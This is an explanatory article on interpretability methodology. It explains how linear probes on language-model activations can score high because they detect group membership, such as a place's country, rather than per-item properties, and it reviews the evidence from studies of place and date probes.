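# Spurious high accuracy when linear probes are tested on new items

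## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input, such as where a named city lies or whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the network. Probes need little beyond labelled examples and access to the network's internals, and they have become common in research on language, vision and speech models. When a probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property, but it can also score very high for reasons that have little to do with the property.

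### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes this running sum, the "residual stream", as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. In Llama-2, Meta's 2023 family of language models, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

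A three-token name produces about a hundred activations in a 32-layer model, one for each token at each layer, and the researcher has to choose which to probe. For a name, the usual choice is the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last position has access to the whole name. Other researchers average over positions, as Klein (2026) did for restaurant reviews and short biographies in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. To choose a layer, many studies fit a probe at every layer and compare the scores. This comparison has to leave out the test items, since the best of thirty test scores will slightly overstate the probe's accuracy.

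### The probe in its two forms

For a yes/no property the standard probe is logistic regression. Write h for the activation. The probe has one weight per number in h, collected in a vector w, and an offset b, and it outputs a probability

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical training objective. Over N training items with labels y of 0 or 1, the weights minimise

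−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖².

The sum penalises confident wrong answers heavily. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher tunes its strength α on separate data. With more than two labels, a matrix W replaces w, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. The softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add to one. In both cases the training problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in an optimum that is only local.

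In language research a "probe" long meant a classifier, but *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that nothing requires this, since the property need not be a category. Latitude is a number, and so is a year of death. Here the usual probe is ridge regression. Stack the activations of n training items into a matrix A, one row per item, and their true values into a matrix Y. The probe's weights are

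Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

and its predictions are AŴ. At λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which with thousands of columns can easily fit accidents of the training items. A larger λ shrinks the weights and makes that harder.

### One probe from start to finish

The best-known probe of this kind predicts where places are. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) first collected items, the things whose properties a probe predicts. They took populated places, natural features and structures from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and dropped those whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 page views over three years. This left 39,585 names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", each with a latitude and longitude.

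They ran every name through Llama-2 and saved the activation at the name's last token for each layer, which gave one matrix A per layer. They split the places into a training set and a test set and fitted a ridge regression on the training set. They chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set, predicting each place with a probe fitted to all the others. (Ridge regression has a shortcut that avoids the refitting.) Then they applied the probe to the test places and compared its predicted coordinates with the true ones.

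The probe's scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the network's depth, the probe explained 88% of the variance in the test coordinates for the smallest Llama-2 model and 91% for the largest. A nonlinear probe added less than two percentage points, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as strong evidence that a linear readout was enough.

Small choices in this procedure matter. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) rescales each activation feature to zero mean and unit variance using only the training data, so that nothing about the test items leaks into the fit. It also uses the same data split at every layer.

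### The scores

Five scores recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of test items that get the right label. If nine items in ten carry the same label, a probe that always outputs it scores 0.9.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the probe's positive calls are right) and recall (how many of the true positives it finds); macro-F1 averages this over all labels, with rare ones counting as much as common ones.
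- AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.
- R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared errors to those of a predictor that outputs the mean for every item; it is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a probe no better than the mean, and negative for a worse one.
- Correlation measures how closely predictions and true values rise and fall together; the Spearman version looks only at their order.

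Low scores are hard to interpret because they can depend on which property the researchers chose to test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy, but predicted whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. The network and the games were the same, but the researchers had first tested a property that the network did not represent linearly.

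### From thermometer to evidence

The word "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, but it can put that information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A probe's score therefore depends on the format of the information as well as its content. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the retina as the standard biological example. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear readout cannot extract it.

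Alain and Bengio also reported that the random layers of a small, untrained network for handwritten digits cut the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. They warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless.

Language researchers had started similar work slightly earlier. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the main critical review of the method, the first such studies appeared in 2015 and trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. Probes of translation systems and sentence encoders followed, mostly for grammatical properties. Researchers used probes because nobody knew what these vectors contained. As scores rose, they drew stronger conclusions. One influential 2018 study concluded from a successful probe for verb tense that the encoder "is storing readable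 tense information". A year later, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy showed anything about the representation or only that the probe had learned the task, and proposed random-label control tasks to tell these apart. Belinkov illustrates the difficulty with a made-up score of 87.8, asking whether it is high or low, and compared with what.

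Probes remained in wide use despite the doubts. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues called them "one of the most widely used tools" in the study of network internals, and papers from the same month, such as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), still use what they call the standard probing setup. But researchers have changed how much weight they put on the results. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) observes that a method developed to diagnose what a layer makes available is now used as evidence of what a model "represents", and lists places, dates, emotions and pain among the properties for which researchers have made that claim.

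### Three claims in one

Researchers usually conclude that a model represents a property if a linear probe trained to predict that property scores high on unseen items. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes this as a standard methodology. The conclusion that "the model represents the property" combines three claims.

The claim that a network represents a property can mean three things. The weakest is predictability, which means that some linear function of the activations predicts the property. Per-item encoding is stronger and means that the activation carries the item's own value, beyond what the item's general class implies. For example, the activation for Lyon would hold Lyon's location, not just the fact that Lyon is in France. Use is a separate claim, that the network uses that value to produce its output.

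A high test score shows that the probe can predict a quantity for items like those in the test set. Such a score can be easy to get. Kutluozen and colleagues show mathematically that a linear probe can accurately read almost any smooth quantity from a large enough set of random features. In their simulation, an untrained network about a hundred units wide gave an R² close to 1.

Most researchers are careful about inferring that a model uses the information a probe can decode. Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that good predictions do not imply such use, and Belinkov's review has a section on the point. Testing for use requires intervention, for instance erasing the direction a probe has found and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. In one study that Belinkov describes, using a probe to adjust activations improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement, but in another,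 removing properties that probes had decoded well did not necessarily harm the model's predictions much.

The step examined here, from using activations to predict a property to concluding that the model encodes it for each item, gets less scrutiny. Barez and colleagues say that probing cannot support the conclusion "the model uses P" but can support "P is encoded", although they too warn that a probe may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that a successful probe shows the activations carry correlational information about the property, which leaves open that the probe has learned a correlate instead.

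Klein gives an example of two probes that get the same score but measure different things. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and let N be the same for the food. The first probe outputs T, and the second outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. Both probes therefore rank every review that praises the service above every review that does not, which gives them an AUROC of 1. But changing whether a review praises the food changes only the second probe's output. Testing on more reviews of this kind would not reveal the difference, because both AUROCs would stay at 1.

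### Items, groups and random splits

Suppose a trainee at an estate agency has to price houses knowing only which neighbourhood each is in. The houses are the items, the price is the property, and the neighbourhood is the group, meaning a coarse class that items belong to and that correlates with the property. There are three neighbourhoods of equal size, with average prices of 200,000, 400,000 and 900,000, and prices within each have a standard deviation of 50,000. The trainee learns the three averages from past sales and quotes them for new houses. These quotes have an R² of about 0.97 on the new houses, but the trainee can't tell which of two houses in the same neighbourhood is more expensive.

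A random split makes this possible. It assigns items to the training and test sets by chance, so almost every neighbourhood in the test set also appears in training, even though the houses are new. Places are grouped by country in the same way, historical figures by century, and objects by kind. Barenholtz says of published probes that random splits test generalisation only to new items from familiar groups. The alternative is to keep each group entirely in one set, as the audio study does with speakers, so that no voice occurs in both.

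Splitting the questions at random can inflate a detector's score, but does not always do so. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, used a set of questions about scientists, with several questions per person. One detector, a small neural network trained on the activations of a Llama model, had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when each scientist's questions were kept together. Another detector scored 0.917 and 0.908 on the same questions. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a random split has inflated it.

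Misleading accuracy has three main sources. The first is a group shortcut, in which the probe detects an item's group from the activation and outputs whatever is typical of that group. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves noted that this could happen with countries on a map. The second is memorisation. If the same word or person occurs in both training and test, the probe can reuse the answer it learned in training. Third, the wording of the input may vary with the property. In Barenholtz's example, stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears.

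## How group membership alone produces high accuracy

### A latitude probe without latitudes

Gurnee and Tegmark explain how a probe could predict latitude from activations that contain no latitudes. Suppose the network has one direction in activation space for each country, standing for "is in this country", and that these directions are almost orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Write u_c for the direction of country c, scaled to length one. The activation h of a place in France then contains u_France and no other country's direction. A probe can add up all the directions, weighting each by its country's average latitude ℓ_c:

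w = Σ ℓ_c u_c, so that w·h ≈ ℓ_c for any place in country c.

The other countries add nothing to the probe's output because the dot product of two orthogonal directions is zero. If French places lie at 46.5 degrees north on average, the probe outputs 46.5 for Lille, Lyon and Marseille. Their true latitudes are 50.6, 45.8 and 43.3. Errors of a few degrees are small when the places range from Patagonia to Svalbard, so the probe gets a high score.

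In this example the network encodes which country each place is in, but nothing about where the countries are. The geography comes from the probe's labels. If each country were assigned a random number in place of its latitude, the same activations would support an equally accurate probe for the random numbers, and nobody would conclude that the network encodes those numbers.

Ridge regression learns this probe from the training data. If the activations consist only of country directions, the ridge formula gives each country's direction u_c the weight ℓ_c · n_c/(n_c + λ), where ℓ_c is the country's average latitude and n_c is its number of training places. With 100 training places and λ = 1, the weight is 99% of the average latitude. The trained probe is then almost identical to the group-mean baseline, which takes each item's true group and predicts that group's average in the training data.

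Directions of this kind seem to exist. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) lists the words that most strongly activate features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For one feature, the top five words are Nottingham, Leicester, Lancashire, Yorkshire and Gloucestershire.

It is less clear whether the country directions are close to orthogonal. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), semantically unrelated concepts tend to get almost orthogonal vectors, but the conditions for this can fail in practice, and France and Belgium are related concepts. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch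 of Wikipedia text. When the network had few dimensions or a penalty on large weights, words that occur together got similar vectors, so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". If country directions behave the same way, those of neighbouring countries overlap.

The construction still works when the country directions overlap. A suitable w exists whenever the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The test places in Barenholtz's reanalysis come from 273 countries, and Llama-2 activations have thousands of dimensions, which is more than enough for 273 linearly independent directions. Overlap does affect the probe's predictions for countries it has never seen, as discussed below.

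### How much of R² the groups can supply

How far a group shortcut can go depends on how much of the property's variance lies between groups. Let m be the true mean of an item's group in the test set and d the item's deviation from it, so that its true value is y = m + d. Split the prediction in the same way, ŷ = m̂ + d̂, where m̂ is the average prediction for the group. Deviations sum to zero within each group, so the cross terms vanish and the squared errors separate:

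Σ(y − ŷ)² = Σ(m − m̂)² + Σ(d − d̂)².

The total variation around the overall mean ȳ separates too, into Σ(m − ȳ)² between groups and Σd² within them. Call the between-group share η². Now define an R² for each part:

R²_between = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)²/Σ(m − ȳ)² and R²_within = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)²/Σd².

Dividing the errors by the total variation gives

1 − R² = η²(1 − R²_between) + (1 − η²)(1 − R²_within).

A pure group shortcut outputs the same value for every item in a group, so every d̂ is zero and its R²_within is 0. If it also gets the group means right, its R² equals η². The estate agency trainee's R² of 0.97 was the η² of the house prices.

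For latitude, with countries as the groups, Barenholtz puts η² at 0.96. Country membership alone can therefore produce an R² of 0.96, and perfect predictions within every country would add at most 0.04. Lower scores are also hard to interpret. A probe with an R² of 0.88 could predict all differences within countries perfectly and have an R²_between of 0.875, or it could miss all of them and have an R²_between of 0.917. Two probes that differ this much within countries can get the same score if they differ slightly in how well they place whole countries.

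R² can even go down when a probe picks up real differences within groups. R²_within is negative if the predicted deviations from the group average have a larger squared error than predicting zero would. If the predictions vary within groups as much as the true values do, their within-group correlation with the true values has to exceed 0.5 for R²_within to be positive. At a correlation of 0.35, such a probe orders items within a group clearly better than chance, but replacing each prediction with the probe's average prediction for the group would raise its R².

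Researchers who want to study per-item encoding therefore need a separate within-group score, which measures how well predictions order or separate items of the same group. For numerical properties, Barenholtz computes this score by subtracting the group means from the test set's predictions and true values, then correlating the remainders (d̂ and d in the notation above). A probe that uses only group membership scores 0 by convention, because its d̂ values do not vary.

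### Ten groups and a yes/no property

Positive labels can be concentrated in a few groups. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 everyday objects in ten groups of 100, labeled by whether an adult can lift the object with one hand. The label is positive for 90% of the objects in four groups, such as fruit and cutlery, and for 5% in the other six, such as furniture and vehicles. That makes 360 + 30 = 390 positive objects and 610 negative ones, so always answering "no" is right 61% of the time.

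A probe that detects only the group labels every object in the four mostly positive groups positive and every other object negative. It classifies 360 objects correctly in the first four groups and 570 in the other six, for an accuracy of 93%. Its F1 is also high, at 0.91. Its AUROC is 0.93 because a randomly drawn positive object usually comes from a higher-scoring group than a randomly drawn negative one does.

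A probe that detects only group membership gets all 70 exceptions wrong, such as the large watermelon among the fruit and the footstool among the furniture, and makes no other errors. The within-group AUROC reveals this because it compares positive items only with negative items of the same group, counting ties as half. A probe that gives every piece of furniture the same score produces only ties there, so its within-group AUROC for furniture is 0.5.

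A probe that reads each object's own value and makes random errors on 7% of objects in every group also has 93% accuracy and an overall AUROC of 0.93, but its within-group AUROC is 0.93 too.

### Why a random split cannot tell them apart

Suppose a researcher trains the probe on a random 800 of the objects and tests it on the other 200. Each group contributes about 80 training objects and 20 test objects. The probe can easily learn from 80 objects whether a group is mostly positive, and the test objects come from the same ten groups with the same rates, so the group shortcut scores about 93% again. Other random splits, cross-validation and a larger dataset would give the same result. The 93% is a correct estimate of accuracy on new fruit and new furniture, but the per-item probe gets the same estimate.

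A group-held-out split holds out whole groups, so the probe is tested on groups it wasn't trained on. Suppose the probe is a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, and the group directions are orthogonal. The direction of a held-out group never occurs in training, so the penalty keeps its weight at zero and the output depends only on the offset. Most of the remaining groups are mostly negative, so the offset pushes the output towards "no". The probe then scores 10% on a mostly positive group and 95% on a mostly negative one. Its average accuracy over all ten groups is 61%, the same as always answering "no".

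| | Accuracy, random split | Overall AUROC | Within-group AUROC | Accuracy on the 70 exceptions | Accuracy, unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 61% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57% | 61% |
| Group shortcut | 93% | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0% | 61% |
| Per-item probe with 7% random errors | 93% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 93% | 93% |

If related groups have overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues suggest, a probe trained on fruit will probably give unseen vegetables the same answer it gives fruit, and that answer will be right for most of them. A probe can therefore succeed on a held-out group because that group and a training group belong to the same broader group. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility for their own tests, noting that the network could have a hierarchy of yes/no features whose boundaries do not match those of countries or decades.

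Within-group scores have a similar weakness. A feature for "is in Scotland" would help a probe order places within the United Kingdom by latitude even if the network encoded no latitudes, so the score depends on how finely the researcher draws the groups. The scores can also be noisy. A sample of 20 test objects from a group that is 5% positive contains one positive object on average. About a third of the time it contains none, and the group's AUROC is then undefined.

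A poor score on held-out groups is also ambiguous, because the network may encode the property for each item even if the trained probe relies on group membership.

### Why training may favour the shortcut

A probe uses group membership when the item's own value is hard to read from the activation, because the group then improves its predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can put weight on features that merely correlate with a property even when the features that carry the property are enough for 100% accuracy by themselves.

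The argument depends on the margin, the distance from the probe's decision boundary to the nearest training item. When one linear boundary can separate the training data perfectly, many others can too, so training accuracy doesn't determine which one the probe learns. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the boundary with the largest margin if it is trained for long enough. Perfectly separable training data are common in probing because activations have so many dimensions. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on an image network, with 100 images each, and every training set was separable.

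A probe can achieve a larger margin by using an item's group as well as its own property. In a small example, each activation consists of two numbers, a signal a for the item's own property and a signal g for its group. Typical positive items have a = 1 and g = 1. Exceptions, which are positive items from mostly negative groups, have a = 3 and g = −1. Negative items have the same values with the signs reversed. A probe that uses only a classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that outputs (a + g)/√2 also classifies everything correctly, but its margin is 1.41, because typical positive items score (1 + 1)/√2 and exceptions score (3 − 1)/√2. This is the largest possible margin, so training converges on a probe that weights the group as heavily as the property itself.

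The general proof starts from the best probe that uses only the property's own features. That probe's weights are multiplied by α, which is slightly below 1, and weights on the group features are added with length √(1 − α²) times that of the original vector, so the total length stays the same. At α = 0.99, the property's own signal loses 1% of its weight, but the group signal gains a weight 14% as long as the original vector. When α is close enough to 1, the gain always outweighs the loss for the items nearest the boundary, provided the group signal pushes them toward the correct side. Items further away can move slightly closer to the boundary without becoming the nearest.

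That proviso matters because, if some exceptions are among the items nearest the boundary (say a = 1 and g = −1), giving weight to the group moves them closer to it. In the two-number example, the probe that reads only a then has the largest margin. The lemma also shows only that the group features get some weight, possibly very little, not that the shortcut dominates.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features. One feature equalled the label exactly. Another, ten times as large, agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining 298 were random noise. A linear classifier trained with the standard logistic loss reached 100% training accuracy. It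 scored below 40% on test data where the large feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, although the perfect feature still matched the label.

The classifier used the large feature for the 90% of examples that fit it and memorised the rest from their noise features. Exceptions near the boundary therefore don't stop a classifier from relying on this shortcut if there are enough other dimensions in which to memorise them. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the shortcut is large enough, there are few enough exceptions and there are enough dimensions. They also prove that this can happen even with fewer features than training examples. An activation with 4,096 numbers, a strong group signal and 7% exceptions looks a lot like this setting.

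Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) report contrary evidence in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated data with a reliable feature and a shortcut, made the shortcut's signal stronger, and compared trained classifiers with the statistically optimal one. Networks with nonlinear layers relied too much on the shortcut, but linear models were "relatively unbiased". This result probably differs from Puli and colleagues' because the data differ. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so no boundary is perfect and the logistic loss has a single best solution. Its predictions do not depend on a signal's size, because doubling a signal halves its weight. Size does matter when the data are separable or the weights are penalized. "Unbiased" here means relying on the shortcut no more than the optimal classifier does, and the optimal classifier uses a shortcut whenever it adds information.

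### Groups tend to have the larger signals

Most probes of numerical properties use ridge regression, which has no margin, but its penalty has a similar effect. Along each principal direction of the training activations (directions ranked by how much variance they account for), ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the ordinary least-squares weight, where s² is the sum of squares of the activations in that direction and λ is the penalty strength. At λ = 100, a direction with s² = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight and one with s² = 100 keeps half. If groups account for the high-variance directions and individual differences for the low-variance ones, the penalty mainly shrinks the weight on individual differences.

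Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a reason to expect word embeddings to encode group membership. They found that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges words by "is a" relations, occur together more often in text. They then proved that, if co-occurrence falls steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the directions along which word embeddings vary most separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, and directions with less variation separate finer ones, such as birds and fish.

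The pattern held in word2vec embeddings and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B model uses to score possible next tokens. The tests used trees of 15 words or fewer and did not cover the middle-layer activations that researchers usually probe.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, found a similar contrast in more than 40 language models. They clustered the models' vectors for 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The clusters matched the human categories fairly well, with an average agreement of about 0.55 at each model's best layer (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Within categories, the models' input embeddings agreed poorly with people's ratings of how typical each item is (a robin is a more typical bird than a bat), with correlations below 0.2 for most models. However, typicality is only one property, and the study didn't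 train a probe for it. A trained probe might have recovered more.

### Do trained probes really mix in correlates?

The proofs concern idealised data, but Kumar and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the margin lemma, also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They made sure that its classifier ignored negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Then they repeatedly trained a linear probe for negation on the activations and deleted the direction it found. The classifier's accuracy fell to random guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data, but not when they were uncorrelated. Deleting only negation would have left the accuracy unchanged, so the deleted directions must have included features of contradiction. On a synthetic dataset, accuracy eventually collapsed at every level of correlation, so repeated deletion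 does some damage by itself.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to train probes on correlates alone. For a concept such as "horse", they trained an ordinary probe and collected images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. These second probes averaged 74% accuracy on real examples of the concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

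The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal. Part of this similarity arises because the first probe was used to select the second one's training images. Animals that resemble a horse may also share features that belong to the concept itself. Even so, the probe trained without examples of the concept scored within seven points of the one trained with them.

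Barenholtz found direct evidence that a probe can leave encoded detail about places unused. Removing the part of the activations predictable from country membership and refitting the probe improved its ordering of places within countries.

### Is group information not knowledge?

"Shortcut" is arguably an unfair name. Being in France is a fact about Lyon that the network had to learn from text. The country-sum probe works on new places only because their activations already distinguish French places from Chilean ones, so its score is good evidence that the network encodes each place's country. The probe is also useful for estimating rough latitudes of places in familiar countries.

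This is right, and it supports the claims that latitude can be predicted from a network's activations and that the network encodes each city's country. It does not support the claim that the network encodes each city's latitude, because the evidence would be the same if the activations for Lille and Marseille contained no information about which is further north.

Gurnee and Tegmark's more ambitious reply is a conjecture that networks represent position through a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which a place is a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, and that larger models add finer scales, such as neighbourhoods within cities. The network would then store a location as a sum of group memberships, much as a postal address does, and with fine enough groups there would be no difference between storing membership and storing location. They also conjecture that the network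 itself combines these memberships with the right weights, as a linear probe would.

If the network encodes membership in regions and cities as well as countries, within-group scores should stay above chance as the groups shrink from countries to regions to cities. If it encoded only countries, a probe would have no information for ordering places within one. And if the network's arrangement of countries reflects geography, a probe trained without any examples from a country should still place that country near its neighbours.

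## Places and dates: how much of a decoded map is country membership

A passable world map could still be decoded from a network that stored only country labels. Researchers have examined this possibility in most detail for places, and most of the evidence comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's original study and Barenholtz's reanalysis of the same names.

### From a few thousand cities to a world map

Two years before that study, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three early language models. The predictions missed by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, so they usually placed a city on the right continent but were not much more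 precise than that. Static embeddings from Word2Vec did about as well. Compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, the best linear probe, on the larger BERT model, had 56% less error, and the Word2Vec probe had 50% less.

Gurnee and Tegmark thought these models were too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters and the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion. They wanted to know whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or representations that reflect the real world, and concluded from their probes that the models learn such representations. Their datasets covered places in the world, the United States and New York City; historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with release dates; and dated news headlines. Their result is still a standard reference. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal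 and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, cite it as evidence of grounded representations and report similar orderings in the embeddings of commercial models.

Part of the score comes from the names themselves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates and dates from spelling alone, using counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. Place names differ between languages, so their spelling is enough to locate many of them. About a quarter of the world places also came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front ("Iowa's Dallas County") so that the last token would not be a state's name. The network still processes the state before that token.

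| Dataset | Llama-2-7B probe, R² | Llama-2-70B probe, R² | Spelling alone, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

For world places, the Llama-2 probes explain 70% to 77% of the variance that spelling does not, so the network clearly contributes something. It may contribute nothing for New York City, where the confidence interval of the spelling score (0.29 to 0.37) includes the larger model's score and lies entirely above the smaller model's. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on this dataset, and suggested that even larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that the larger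 model may simply make better use of the borough names and street numbers in the strings.

### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark knew that a probe could add up country directions, so they trained a separate probe for each country, leaving that country's places out of the training data. They scored these probes by proximity error. For Lyon, this is the share of places whose predicted positions lie closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position does. The best possible value is 0, and random predictions average 0.5. They preferred this measure to distance in kilometres because an error of 500 km matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

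For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving a country's places out of the probe's training data raised the average proximity error from 0.071 to 0.164. Leaving out a US state raised it from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 versus 0.119), but a missing century has training examples on both sides, so a probe can get it roughly right by predicting intermediate dates.

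Gurnee and Tegmark describe the held-out results for places as worse but "clearly better than random". By a rough calculation, the average proximity error of 0.164 over held-out countries is no better than finding the right continent and guessing within it. Among the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent, 29% are in Europe, 31% in the Americas, 22% in Asia, 11% in Oceania and 7% in Africa. If a probe put every European place at the position of a random European place, about half of Europe's places would be closer to the target than the guess, for a proximity error of roughly 0.15. With the same method, the error would be about 0.15 in the Americas, 0.11 in Asia and less elsewhere.

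On maps of these predictions, held-out countries tend to lie in the correct direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the correct place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has learned its own coordinates, and that the probe has only memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

Overlapping country directions would produce the same pattern. If activations for Portuguese places partly resemble those for Spanish ones, a probe trained without Portuguese places will give them coordinates like Spain's but shifted toward the middle of the map. The predictions will be on the correct side of the map but too close to the middle. On this account, the network does not represent coordinates, but it does encode some geography, because nearby countries have similar activations.

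They also checked whether one probe works for different kinds of places. A network might have one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, and a probe trained on both would add them together. So they held out all items of one kind, such as natural landmarks, and trained on the rest. Proximity error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 in the largest model. That is good evidence against separate directions for cities and lakes, but it doesn't test whether the probe relies on country membership. A lake and a city in France can both activate the same "France" direction, so a probe that adds up country directions would pass easily.

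Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some whose activity tracked latitude, longitude or date. Nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates, so the direction is not just an artifact of fitting the probe. But the two space neurons they switched off in the 7-billion-parameter model look like detectors of coarse regions. Without the first, the model got worse at predicting climate codes, mostly for tropical places. Without the second, it got worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". A detector for the tropics or for Europe will correlate with latitude across the world, but it cannot help order the towns within one country.

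### What the country alone would score

Barenholtz reran the probes on the released names, using Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, an open model trained on about a seventh as much text. The Llama-2 probe reached an R² of 0.87, close to the published 0.88. The group-mean baseline for countries scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

So a table with one row per country scores higher than the Llama-2 probe. The table uses the true country, while the probe has only the activations, which makes the table's score the most that country membership could contribute. All of the published R² could therefore have come from the network identifying the correct country most of the time.

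A probe that had learned only country membership would have a correlation of zero within countries. Barenholtz found within-country correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama-2, compared with 0.20 and 0.12 in Pythia and 0.06 and 0.05 in averaged GloVe vectors, which are static embeddings. Resampling whole countries confirmed that Llama-2's lead over the static vectors was not due to chance, but that lead adds little to R².

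Discarding the ordering within countries improved the predictions. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and to 0.94 for longitude. For latitude, the squared error fell from about 12% of the total variation to 7%. This error has a part within countries and a part between them. The replaced predictions are constant within each country, so they miss all of the within-country variation, which is 4% of the total. The other 3% comes from misplacing whole countries, which the replacement doesn't change. The original predictions must therefore have had a within-country error of about 9%, more than twice the within-country variation. Within each country, they were far more scattered than the real places are, and averaging removed that scatter.

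The rise in R² is evidence of large scatter. It would occur with any map whose errors are larger than its countries, whether the network stored countries or coordinates.

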